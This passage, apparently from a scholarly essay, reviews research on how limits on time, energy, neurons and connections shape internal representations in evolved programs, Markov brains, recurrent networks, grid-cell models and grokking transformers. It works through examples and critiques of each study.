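The second column refers to a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. For each instruction it copies, the ancestor's central loop goes through four steps:

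1. Copy the instruction.
2. Subtract one from a counter of the instructions that remain.
3. Check whether the counter has reached zero.
4. If it has not, jump back to the start of the loop.

Only the first two steps of the loop carry out its task. Some evolved programs contain two or three copies of these steps in a row, so they check the counter and jump back less often. This reduces the loop's work but keeps the loop, whereas unrolling a recurrent network removes it.

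Suppose each step takes one cycle and a program has 20 instructions. At four cycles per instruction, copying it takes 20 × 4 = 80 cycles. Repeating the work steps once adds two instructions but reduces the average to three cycles per instruction, so the total falls to 22 × 3 = 66. Repeating them again adds two more instructions and reduces the total to 64. Each repetition saves less than the one before and lengthens the program that has to be copied.

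Ray's results show the same trade-off. The 24-instruction program is one instruction longer than the shortest, but copies itself in 95 cycles instead of 114, so selection for speed can favour longer code for the same job. Ray also doubts that the runs that ended with longer programs had got stuck at poor solutions, because most of these programs were more efficient per instruction. This argument is only partly convincing, because a program has to copy its whole length, and the 43-instruction program takes one and a half times as long to do this as the 24-instruction one. Running the system for longer produced no significant further improvement, so the mechanism a run ended with depended on the route evolution took as well as on selection for speed.

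The counter is a representation in the weak sense, because it records how much copying remains, which cannot be determined from the instruction being copied. The unrolled programs still count down, but scarce time led them to check the count less often.

### Falling blocks and a blind spot

Tierra's programs had very little to perceive, whereas Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, evolved agents that had to judge objects in their surroundings. They measured how much information about those objects the agents held internally. They chose a task that is hard to do without internal representations, an earlier version of the block-catching task that researchers later used to study integrated information.

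The agent sits at the bottom of a world 20 units wide and 20 high, whose left and right edges join. A block falls diagonally towards it, one unit down and one unit sideways at each of 20 time steps. The agent can move one unit left or right per step, and should catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It has two sensors on each side of a blind spot two units wide. Each sensor registers only whether part of the block is directly above it.

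Because of the blind spot, only three of the eight possible sensor readings show whether the block is small or large. For example, if only the two left sensors are active, a small block may be covering just those two, or a large block may be covering them and the blind spot. A second reading can distinguish them. If the agent stays still and the block moves one unit to the right, a small block will cover only the inner left sensor, while a large one will cover both inner sensors. As in the later version of the task, the agent also needs at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving.

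Marstaller and colleagues compared two kinds of controller, each with four input nodes, two output nodes and ten internal nodes. The first was an artificial neural network in which evolution could change the connections as well as the weights. The second was a "Markov brain", a network of on/off nodes joined by logic gates. Each gate reads up to four nodes and uses a lookup table of at most 16 rows to determine what it writes to up to four others. Both controllers could store information by feeding a node's output back into the network.

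For each kind of controller, the researchers ran evolution 200 times, with 100 agents per generation for 10,000 generations. Every agent faced all 80 combinations of block size, direction and starting position. Its chance of reproducing was proportional to

1.1^(correct decisions − incorrect decisions).

An agent with 60 correct decisions and 20 incorrect ones scores 1.1^40, or about 45. Correcting one mistake raises the score to 1.1^42, or about 55, so each correction increases the agent's expected number of offspring by 21% relative to its rivals.

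### Information beyond the sensors

Marstaller and colleagues define R, their measure of representation, as

R = H(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S).

E is the state of the environment, M is the agent's internal state and S is its sensor reading. H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment, in bits, for someone who knows only the sensor reading. H(E|M,S) is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the internal state. R is therefore how much knowing the internal state reduces the uncertainty.

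Suppose the only relevant fact is whether the block is large or small. The sensor readings determine its size a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time both sizes are equally likely. The uncertainty about size given the sensor readings is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 bits. The table shows R for agents with a single internal node.

| What the internal node does | Uncertainty that remains (bits) | R (bits) |
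|---|---|---|
| Copies one of the sensors | 0.75 | 0 |
| Records the size, always correctly | 0 | 0.75 |
| Records the size, correctly 90% of the time | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In the third case, the node leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty when the sensors are ambiguous, and 0.75 × 0.47 = 0.35. A camera's internal state depends entirely on the light currently reaching it, so its R is zero no matter how detailed its pictures are.

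R therefore measures representation in the weak sense. It cannot establish representation in the strong sense, because it does not depend on whether anything in the agent uses the information. A node that was on for every small block and off for every large one would have the same R even if it had no connection to the motors. R also depends on which facts the experimenters include. Marstaller and colleagues chose four: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, its size and its direction. They accept that this choice reflects their own view of what matters.

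### What evolved

In 18 of the 200 runs with Markov brains, evolution produced an agent that made no mistakes. None of the neural networks managed this, although the best made 77 of 80 decisions correctly and the networks' average performance was still rising when the experiment ended. R increased over the generations in both groups, but more in the Markov brains. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better (rank correlation 0.55), but there was no significant relation in the neural networks (−0.10).

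Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks had more difficulty forming memories because each unit can only add up its inputs and pass the total through an S-shaped function, whereas a logic gate can combine its inputs in any way. The experiment isn't a fair comparison of the two, since the same mutation rate may suit one better than the other. In an earlier test with neural networks whose connections were fixed, R stayed about the same while performance improved, so better performance doesn't reliably indicate a higher R, at least in networks of this kind.

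Other measurements suggest that the Markov brains used what they stored. As the brains evolved, their sensor readings at first predicted their next movement better, then less well, so their internal states must have come to have more influence. These states also carried more information about the situation two steps earlier than about the present one, and less about the situation three steps earlier. This fits the task, which requires an agent to compare readings and act soon afterwards.

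The information was often spread over several nodes. In one flawless Markov brain, some nodes mainly carried information about one feature, such as size, while others carried information about several. Its internal nodes could also read the state of its motors, so the motors could serve as a memory of its last action.

The experiment by Marstaller and colleagues shows that selection can produce representations in the weak sense when a task needs them, even from random starting points. They found that agents could succeed at this task only with memory, so the experiment does not test whether selection would still produce representations if simpler mechanisms worked equally well. It also does not show that representations save resources, because using more of the ten internal nodes did not lower an agent's score if its decisions stayed the same.

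### Rewarding representations directly

If a task requires memory, selecting for memory as well as success might speed up evolution. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) introduced this approach, and Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, examined when and why it works. He multiplied an agent's usual score by

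1 + R/R_max,

where R_max is the highest value R could take. In his first experiments, which included three facts about the block, R_max was 3 bits. An agent that increased its R from zero to 0.63 bits would therefore gain 21%, as much as it would by correcting one mistake.

With this bonus, Markov brains improved faster and made better decisions on average, for several kinds of gate and for all eight combinations of block sizes and blind spots that Kirkpatrick tried. He attributes the improvement to the order in which useful mutations appear. A mutation that makes a node record the block's size does not improve decisions until another mutation connects that node to the motors. The bonus lets selection preserve the first mutation, which could otherwise easily disappear before the second arrives.

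In an experiment with five kinds of gate, brains that evolved with the bonus had about half a gate more on average than those that evolved without it. About 8% of connections formed short loops in both cases, so the improvement didn't come from having more of the loops that memory requires.

Selecting for R reduced the number of trials needed per generation. In another experiment, Kirkpatrick scored each generation on a random sample of the 64 possible block falls, then tested the final agents on all of them. With 16 falls per generation and the bonus for R, Markov brains made 92.4% of decisions correctly. Without the bonus, they needed 32 falls per generation to reach 93.1%. Calculating R takes computer time, but halving the number of trials saved more, and the average run took about 1,800 seconds instead of 2,370. However, each generation faced a new random sample, so over 10,000 generations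 each lineage met every kind of fall many times. The comparison therefore does not show that the agents could handle situations their ancestors had never met.

In a separate experiment, Kirkpatrick evolved agents on one pair of block sizes and tested them on another. Agents evolved with the bonus did better in three of eight comparisons, with no significant difference in the other five. Storing more information about the blocks therefore sometimes helped agents generalise, but only modestly.

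Recurrent neural networks in which every unit connects to the next layer gained nothing from the bonus. Kirkpatrick suggests that information already flows everywhere in such a network, so evolution has to remove connections instead of creating them. Controllers built from branching mathematical formulas stored more information when he rewarded R but performed no better.

More representation was not always better in Markov brains either. Kirkpatrick used a search method that keeps the best agent found for each combination of R and "smearedness", the extent to which information about the same feature is spread over several nodes. The search included R values above 2 bits, but average performance on the block task was highest at 0.8 to 1.0 bits, with moderate smearedness. On a second task, in which agents had to remember a number and compare it with a later one, average performance was highest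 at 1.0 to 1.2 bits. Beyond some point, extra information about the environment seems to bring no further benefit, even when there is no penalty for storing it.

Natural selection has no separate bonus for R, so these experiments don't show that brains evolve representations because representations save resources. They suggest that the difficulty of finding a useful representation can keep evolution from producing one, even if it would increase fitness overall once complete.

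### Learning half a skill

Kirkpatrick suspects that too much smearing makes brains harder to evolve, because one mutation then affects several features. But overlap can also be an advantage. In *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, Stone (2007) studied networks that store every association across the same weights, so learning one association can change the response to another.

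One example is a network with two inputs and one output, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It should learn two associations. Inputs of 1 and 0 should produce 1, and inputs of 0.6 and 0.8 should produce 1.4. Weights of 1 and 1 give both results. If the network is born with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, it outputs 0.4 in both cases. It is then trained on only the second association, with the smallest change to the weights that corrects the output. This adds 0.6 to the first weight and 0.8 to the second, so both become 1. The network now gets the first association right too, although it was never trained on it.

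Stone calls this free-lunch learning. Similarly, when people learn where the letters are on an unfamiliar keyboard and partly forget, relearning some of the positions brings back others. In networks, the effect depends on the starting weights. If the same network started with weights of 1 and 0.2, it would already get the first association right, and practising the second would spoil it. When networks with two weights start at random points around the ideal weights, practising one association improves the other 68% of the time on average. Selection can favour networks whose initial weights make practice helpful.

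Stone evolved populations of 1,000 networks, each with 20 weights. Fitness depended on 20 associations, but each network learned only ten of them in its lifetime. Errors after learning counted for 95% of fitness and errors at birth for 5%, to represent a small penalty for having to learn. Offspring inherited the weights their parents were born with, not the changes made by learning.

After 21 generations, practising ten associations was enough to reduce the error on the other ten to almost zero. In a control condition, Stone chose the inputs so that learning one set could not affect the other. Those networks took around 60 generations to bring the error below 1. Networks that could not learn improved most slowly.

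All the networks had 20 weights, so the advantage came from needing less learning rather than fewer weights. Less learning matters because an animal that is practising isn't eating and may be easier to catch. The comparison is also narrower than Stone's title suggests. The control condition removed only the overlap between associations. Each association still depended on many weights, so overlap explains the difference rather than distribution as such.

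The saving also requires the two halves of a skill to stay together for many generations, because only then can practising one half come to supply the other. When Stone replaced the practised associations with new random ones in every generation, evolution was slower than in any other condition. When the associations stayed the same, a heavier penalty on learning made behaviour become innate faster but slowed the evolution of skills that networks acquired without practice.

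### Charging for brain size

None of these evolutionary experiments penalised agents or neural networks for having more components. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) evolved networks with and without an energy penalty that grew with network size, to compare two ideas about brain evolution. The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains evolved because they help animals cope with change. The expensive brain hypothesis adds that a brain can grow only if the animal takes in more energy or uses less in other organs.

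The agents searched for food on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each could see the colours of the cells around it and had 100 steps to eat as much food and as little poison as possible. Those steps spanned one to four seasons, each with its own colours for food and poison. Each agent trained for 1,000 such episodes before the researchers scored it, and passed on its initial weights, not its learned ones. Every run had 150 agents per generation and lasted 400 generations, with 20 runs for each combination of number of seasons and energy cost.

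The size of a network was the number of its connections plus the number of its units, not counting inputs. Every network started with a size of 254. Without a cost for size, an agent used 0.01 units of energy per step, or one unit per episode, which is the amount in one edible item. With the cost, it used

0.01 × (current size/254)

units per step. A network that doubled in size therefore had to find one more edible item per episode to break even.

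When there was no penalty for size, networks grew in all four environments, and the number of seasons did not significantly affect their final size. With a penalty, networks evolved to be smaller in every environment, but the amount of food gathered did not differ significantly. Much of the extra size in the first group had apparently brought little benefit. The penalty had the largest effect in the environment with four seasons, where networks grew at first but began to shrink after about 150 generations, and ended up smaller than those that evolved with one or two seasons.

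Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that their results support the expensive brain hypothesis, because agents in more seasonal environments gathered less food and so had less energy for a large network. A statistical analysis linked more seasons to smaller networks through lower food intake. But agents in this simulation could not run out of energy, and their score was what they gained from food minus what they lost. Under this rule, an extra connection is worthwhile if it brings in more energy than it uses, regardless of how much the agent eats overall. The networks may have stayed small because extra connections helped less in the four-season environment, not because the agents lacked the energy for them.

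The researchers also measured each network's structure, using the balance between separate groups of units and efficient communication across the whole network. This measure was lower when larger networks used more energy, and significantly lower in three of the four environments. To test whether selection had acted on structure itself, they ran evolution again with random scores, so that success at finding food did not affect selection. Networks of a given size had much the same structure as before. Making larger networks use more energy therefore seems to have changed their structure mainly by changing their size.

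Smaller networks did not necessarily have fewer representations. All the networks were feedforward, so they could not keep track of the season in their activity. They did not need to, because a colour that marked food in one season never marked poison in another, so a fixed response to each colour would work all year. The experiment shows that an energy penalty can shrink networks with no measurable loss of performance, but it could not test whether the penalty favours or removes memory of earlier steps, because these networks had none. Heesom-Green and colleagues are now testing networks with loops, which could have such a memory.

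## Networks trained to use less energy

Heesom-Green and colleagues penalised size in networks without loops. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (2022), Ali, Ahmad and colleagues trained networks with loops, whose only task was to keep their own activity low. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain predicts what its senses are about to register, cancels the part it predicted correctly and passes on the errors. Modellers usually build this arrangement into a network by hand, but Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether it would appear on its own.

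### Cancelling the expected input

Each network had 784 units, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit. It saw ten images in a row, which ran through the digits in order from a random starting point, with 0 following 9. The handwriting varied but the order never did. At each step, the units followed the rule

aₜ = xₜ + Whₜ₋₁, hₜ = max(0, aₜ).

Here xₜ is the brightness of the pixels, W contains the weights of the connections between units, hₜ is the units' output, and aₜ is the total input to each unit, called its preactivation. Training adjusted only W, to minimise the average absolute value of aₜ. The pixels' connections were fixed, so the units could not ignore the images and had to save energy by inhibiting one another at the right time and by the right amount.

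If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the other units inhibit its unit by 0.8, the preactivation and the output are both zero. If they inhibit it by 2, the output is still zero, but the preactivation is −1.2, which the training penalises because inhibitory signals use energy too.

Inhibition is more accurate when the network can predict the next digit. Suppose a pixel is fully bright in 80% of nines and dark in all other images. A network that cannot predict when a nine is coming does best by not inhibiting that pixel's unit, and the unit's average preactivation is 0.08. A network that inhibits the unit by 1 just before each nine makes an error only when the pixel is dark, in 20% of nines, so the average falls to 0.02.

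The trained networks did this. Their inhibition took the shape of the next digit and became sharper later in the sequence, when the networks had seen more digits.

Ali and colleagues compared ten of these networks with ten that they trained to minimise only the units' output. They measured energy use as one third average output and two thirds average signalling across connections, because signalling at synapses uses more of the cortex's energy than spikes do. The networks trained on output alone had lower output but much stronger inhibitory connections, so they used more energy overall. The result held when the researchers changed the weight given to spikes, from nothing to ten times as much.

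The researchers trained a third set of networks to minimise output plus a penalty on large weights, and tuned the penalty to bring energy use as close as possible to that of the first set. These networks could use similarly little energy, but they relied on broad inhibition instead of sharp predictions of the next digit. This counts against the paper's title, because it suggests that low energy use does not by itself require sharp prediction.

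### Units that predict and units that signal errors

Ali and colleagues looked at the last step of each sequence to find units that made predictions. Training pushes preactivations towards zero, so a unit whose preactivation stays away from zero is probably useful to the rest of the network. They counted a unit as predictive if, for at least one digit, zero lay outside a 99% interval around its median preactivation. They then replaced the second-to-last digit with a wrong one and looked for units whose average response changed, which they took to signal errors.

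On average, a network had about 17 prediction units and 552 error units. The prediction units were mostly near the edges of the image, where pixels are almost always black and the input rarely disturbs them. With these units switched off, activity still fell from the first image to the second, but no further. The network's predictions stopped improving and resembled a blurred median of all the digits. Switching off the same number of other units had little effect. The early fall seems to come from error units quickly inhibiting one another, while the prediction units combine evidence over several steps.

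The researchers repeated the experiment with small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and frogs, shown in a fixed order. Of the 3,072 units in each network, on average only about two were prediction units and 179 were error units. As before, switching off the prediction units stopped the networks from reducing their energy use over the sequence.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the preactivation is the same as predicting the input with its sign reversed. The preactivation, aₜ, is the input plus the signal from the other units, so it is zero only when that signal exactly cancels the input. The training objective therefore already rewarded prediction, and only the division of labour between units was emergent.

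The prediction units are representations in the weak sense. A carelessly written 4 can look like a 9, and the earlier digits resolve the ambiguity. Even an untrained network with loops carries some trace of earlier images, and the penalty organised that trace into a record of the network's place in the sequence. This happened only because the digits came in a fixed order, since such a record would save no energy if the order were random. It is harder to say whether the units are representations in the strong sense, because the networks had no behaviour to guide and a wrong prediction led only to more activity.

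Ali and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept because both sets of images were small. They see no reason why longer sequences with more categories would give a different result, but they did not test any. A more basic limitation is that the networks had to receive every pixel at full strength, because an animal can also save energy by having less sensitive eyes.

### The energy wasted by useless memory

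Ali and colleagues cite a result from physics that seems to make their finding more general. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered any system that a changing signal pushes around, such as a molecule in a cell. Each time the signal changes, it does work on the system, which then settles while exchanging heat with its surroundings. The system's state, s, carries some information about the current value of the signal, x. Part of that information also helps predict the next value. Still and colleagues proved that the average energy lost while the signal changes, measured in units of k_BT, is

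I(sₜ; xₜ) − I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁).

The first term is the information the state carries about the current signal, and the second is the information it carries about the next one. The unit k_BT is the typical energy of random thermal motion, about 0.025 electronvolts at room temperature. Settling can waste more energy, but the amount it wastes can't be negative, so the sum of these differences over a whole run is a lower limit on the energy lost.

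Suppose the signal has two equally common values, and a molecule with two states settles into the state that matches the signal 90% of the time. Its state carries 0.53 bits of information about the current signal. If the molecule settles fully at each step, the table shows how much of this information is useful for prediction and how much energy the molecule wastes per step.

| Chance that the signal repeats | Predictive information (bits) | Useless information (bits) | Energy lost as the signal changes (k_BT) | Total energy lost (k_BT) |
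|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The molecule responds to the signal in the same way in all three rows. Only the predictability of its surroundings changes.

Still and colleagues conclude that a system that keeps memory and runs as efficiently as possible has to be predictive. The condition about memory is essential because a molecule that ignores the signal has no memory of it and no predictive information about it, so the minimum energy it must waste is also zero. If saving energy were all that mattered, ignoring the signal would do as well as predicting it perfectly. Still and colleagues answer that many biological functions require some correspondence between a system and its environment. That is plausible, but it makes the function, rather than efficiency, the reason for having any memory.

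The molecule can be predictive without having a representation, even in the weak sense. Its state helps predict the next signal only because the next signal resembles the current one, so anyone who already knew the current signal would learn nothing more about the next one from the molecule.

The limit may also be far below the energy a system uses. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that information useless for prediction accounts for all the wasted energy in their simple models when the signal changes extremely slowly, but not when it changes faster. Each bit of useless information wastes at least 0.69 k_BT, about a twenty-ninth of the energy that a molecule of ATP releases. The blowfly's light-sensitive cell, a neuron, uses about 7 million ATP molecules per bit, so even if every bit were useless, the limit would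 account for only about one part in 200 million of the cell's energy use.

Better prediction can take more energy. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors*, modelled a channel in a cell membrane that opens when several signalling molecules bind to it together. Requiring more molecules to bind improved the channel's memory and predictions but also increased its power consumption. Physics also does not always favour systems that waste little energy. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) discusses the result alongside a theory in which, other things being equal, a driven system is more likely to end up in states whose history reliably dissipated work.

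### Grid-like codes for position

Unlike Still's molecule, which could ignore its signal, a network that has to track its own position needs memory. If it receives only its current speed and direction, it has to add up its movements, as the desert ant does. Mammals seem to do this partly with grid cells, in a region next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor, whereas a place cell in the hippocampus fires at only one or a few.

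In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 units to report their coordinates in a simulated arena. Training minimised the error in position plus two penalties, on the size of the input and output weights and on the squared activity of the units. Cueva and Wei called the activity penalty a metabolic cost. Some units developed grid-like patterns and others responded near walls. The grids appeared only with both the activity penalty and random noise in the units. In a square arena, the grids tended to be rectangular, which is not quite like those of animals.

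The activity penalty here changed the form of a representation that the network needed in any case.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, doubt even this conclusion. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in an arena 2.2 m square. Most achieved an error below 10 cm, but few developed even one grid-like unit. Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They appeared when the outputs were bumps of activity centred on different places, each surrounded by a ring of inhibition with a particular shape that real place cells lack. They did not appear when the outputs were coordinates or simple bumps without the ring. When the researchers varied the bumps' sizes and gave each output several of them, as in real place cells, the networks tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

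The random starting point also affected whether grids appeared. In a search of 1,086 runs with a closely related kind of output, one run produced convincing grids, but two others that differed only in their starting point did not. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had in effect built the grids into the training target.

This is strong evidence that tracking position does not by itself lead to grids. It is weaker evidence against Cueva and Wei's finding about energy, because the settings Schaeffer and colleagues say they varied include a penalty on weights but not on activity.

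Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and give the number of neurons a central role. Suppose an animal has to distinguish 35 positions along a track. With one place cell for each position, it needs 35 neurons. It could instead use a ring of five neurons and a ring of seven, with one neuron active in each. At every step, the activity in both rings moves on by one neuron. Because 5 and 7 have no common factor, each position has its own pair of active neurons, so 12 neurons are enough. Six neurons would be enough if each position were assigned an arbitrary combination of active and inactive neurons, since there are 2^6 = 64 combinations, but the animal would need a separate rule for how each combination changes at each step.

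Each ring corresponds to a module, a group of grid cells with the same spacing. The table shows which codes Dorrell and Whittington found to be best when neurons are scarce and cannot have negative activity.

| | Movement need not update the code | Movement must update the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective does not benefit from combinations of neurons** | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
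| **Objective benefits from combinations of neurons** | Cells that fire at several scattered places | Several modules of grid cells |

When neurons are plentiful, place cells are best in all four cases. A shortage of neurons can therefore change the best code for position from a place code to a grid code, but only if the animal has to update the code as it moves.

Trained networks do not necessarily use their grid units, even though grids are the mathematical optimum. Dorrell and Whittington describe work on standard recurrent networks that track their position using units with striped firing patterns, and can do so without the grid units. The grid units in such a network carry information about position but do little to guide behaviour, so they are poor candidates for representations in the strong sense. There is better evidence that the brain uses its grid cells, since mice with disrupted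 grid cells but intact place-sensitive cells were worse at tracking their position.

### Long wires and few connections

Ali and colleagues note that their measure of energy leaves out the upkeep of long connections. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg and colleagues gave the units of recurrent networks positions in a simulated three-dimensional space and penalised long connections while the networks learned a simple inference task. The networks developed tightly connected clusters with a few links between them, and units with similar functions were close together. Many units responded to a mixture of features, as neurons in the cortex often do. The task required the networks to use information about a goal, so the penalty affected where and how they held that information rather than whether they had it.

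A limit on the number of connections can also affect what a network retains. In *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) compared several ways of training networks to classify video clips with sound. In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when the units it joins are active together. Their version also made a unit's outgoing connections compete and allowed no negative weights. In the main comparisons, each network kept only about 10% of its connections.

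To measure how economical a network was, the researchers trained a compressed summary of its last hidden layer. They then divided the information the summary retained about that layer by the information it carried about the clip's category. A summary that retains 44 bits about the layer and carries 2 bits about the category has a ratio of 22. The table gives results for clips from 100 categories. Backpropagation is the usual way to calculate weight changes for gradient descent, while target propagation gives each layer its own target.

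| Training method | Accuracy, one hidden layer | Ratio | Accuracy, five hidden layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 62.8% | 25 | 59.1% | 189 |
| Target propagation | 62.7% | 100 | 57.2% | 82 |
| Backpropagation without negative weights | 56.0% | 18 | 2.0% | undefined |
| Hebbian learning | 60.7% | 21 | 56.9% | 22 |

With five hidden layers, the Hebbian networks were almost as accurate as the others but retained far less irrelevant detail. With one hidden layer, ordinary backpropagation came close to the same ratio, and forbidding negative weights lowered it further, so a low ratio does not require the Hebbian rule. An older Hebbian rule with no limit on the number of connections did about as well, with an accuracy of 61.3% and a ratio of 20, so scarce connections are unlikely to be the main cause. However, backpropagation was both more accurate and more economical on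 handwritten digits, and Hebbian networks with ten hidden layers classified only 7–10% of the clips correctly.

Inoue and colleagues stress that their ratio is a proxy for the burden of maintaining a representation and does not measure energy. Their networks were also feedforward and received each clip as a single average over time, so their internal states carried no information beyond the current input. The amount of that information that reached the last layer changed.

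## Networks that move from memorising to a rule

A network can answer all its training examples correctly by storing each one separately, but it may then fail on examples outside its training set. In the 1980s connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, wanted networks to find the regularities behind their examples instead. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested whether training a network on facts about families could achieve this.

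### Two families in six units

Hinton drew two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. Together they contain 104 facts, for example that Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. The network received a person and a relationship, and had to name whoever completed the fact. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. These 24 person units fed into a layer of only six units.

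After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network got all of them right. One of the six units mainly distinguished English people from Italians, another the three generations, and a third the branches of the family. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the matching Italian, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other. None of the six encoded the person's sex, probably because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer.

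Hinton tested the network on the four remaining facts, then repeated the procedure from different random weights. The first network got all four right and the second got three. Eight answers are very little evidence, especially from networks that had learned 96% of the facts.

Hinton argued that a unit uses its capacity better by capturing a regularity that applies to many facts than by storing a single fact. But six on-off units have 64 possible patterns, more than enough to give 24 people arbitrary codes, so the narrow layer alone did not force the network to encode generation. The later layers, which were also small, had to turn the codes into answers, and this is easier if the codes reflect the structure of the families. Hinton's result suggests that limited capacity favours shared features, but he did not test this by comparing layers of different widths.

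### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Later researchers used modular addition, which has many more examples to withhold from training. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and wraps around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, which any computer could store, unlike the lookup tables in philosophers' thought experiments. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on part of such a table could get all their training sums right while failing on the rest, and then, much later in training, start getting the rest right too. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

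Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained it on 30% of the sums with a penalty on the size of its weights. It soon got all the training sums right, but took about 10,000 passes through them to reach nearly 100% on the others. By then it was adding numbers by rotating points around circles:

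1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

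The numbers start again at 0 because 113 steps make a whole number of turns. The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. If k is 14, an answer wrong by 8 is 14 × 8 = 112 steps away, almost a full turn, and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, their scores add up to 5 for the right answer and only 1.4 for the answer wrong by 8.

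There is good evidence that the network used this method. For 433 of the 512 neurons in its main hidden layer, a single frequency explained most of the neuron's activity. The part of the network that turned this activity into scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. The strongest evidence is that removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network considerably worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%.

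Nanda and colleagues also found that the network built the rule gradually. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the circular method grew stronger, although accuracy on new sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. Its weights shrank throughout these last two phases. Without a weight penalty or something similar, their networks did not grok at all.

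The network is a counterexample to Levesque's argument that, without a lookup table, the only way to add is to take numbers apart and combine stored sums. It does neither, though the counterexample is limited because the network adds only two small numbers. It still shows that ruling out a table can leave compact methods that nobody had thought of.

### A price that rises with the number of examples

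Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by what each mechanism costs. Their networks minimise

total = error + (α/2) × P²,

where P² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Memorising and the rule are not functionally equivalent, because they give different answers to new sums. But they give the same answers to the training sums, which are all that training takes into account, so the penalty can decide between them. A network can also lower its error by giving right answers higher scores, which usually takes larger weights. The mechanism that produces high scores with smaller weights is what Varma and colleagues call more efficient.

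A network that has learned the rule already gives the right answer to any sum added to the training set, so its weights need not change, whereas a memorising network has to store the new sum. If the rule adds a fixed 30 units to the penalty and memorising adds 0.02 units per example, memorising has the smaller penalty below 1,500 examples and the rule has the smaller penalty above that. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the crossover stays at 1,500. Similarly, β in Icard's formula changes the size of an advantage but not its direction.

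This explains why a network would end up with the rule, but the delay occurs only if the rule is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simple simulation with two ready-made mechanisms. When the generalising mechanism was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When it was less efficient, performance on new examples never improved, and when the two were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

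They then tested four predictions on real networks:

- **Prices.** To measure the price of memorising, they gave networks random answers, which no rule can predict. The weights needed for a given score grew with the number of examples. In networks that used the rule, they did not.
- **Returning to memorising.** They trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued with only a few hundred. Accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero, although the networks still got every training sum right. They called this ungrokking.
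- **Strength of the penalty.** The size of the training set at which ungrokking began did not depend on α. The same was true of most of the nine other tasks they tried.
- **Mixtures.** Near the crossover, a network might combine the two mechanisms. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums. The theory allowed this result but did not strictly require it.

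In ungrokking, a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on fewer sums. The rule still works perfectly on those sums, so the network could have kept it without making mistakes. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which mechanisms training finds. Networks that already had the rule reached about 70% accuracy on new sums with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000.

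### Grokking without a penalty

Networks sometimes grok with no weight penalty. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient mechanisms.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer another explanation. Once a network gets every training sum right, it can keep reducing its measured error by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the right answer's score is so far ahead that the others are lost to rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1, so the computer records an error of zero and learning stops. When they replaced the usual formula with one less prone to rounding errors, networks grokked addition modulo 113 without any penalty while their weights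 grew substantially, which shows that grokking doesn't require weights to shrink.

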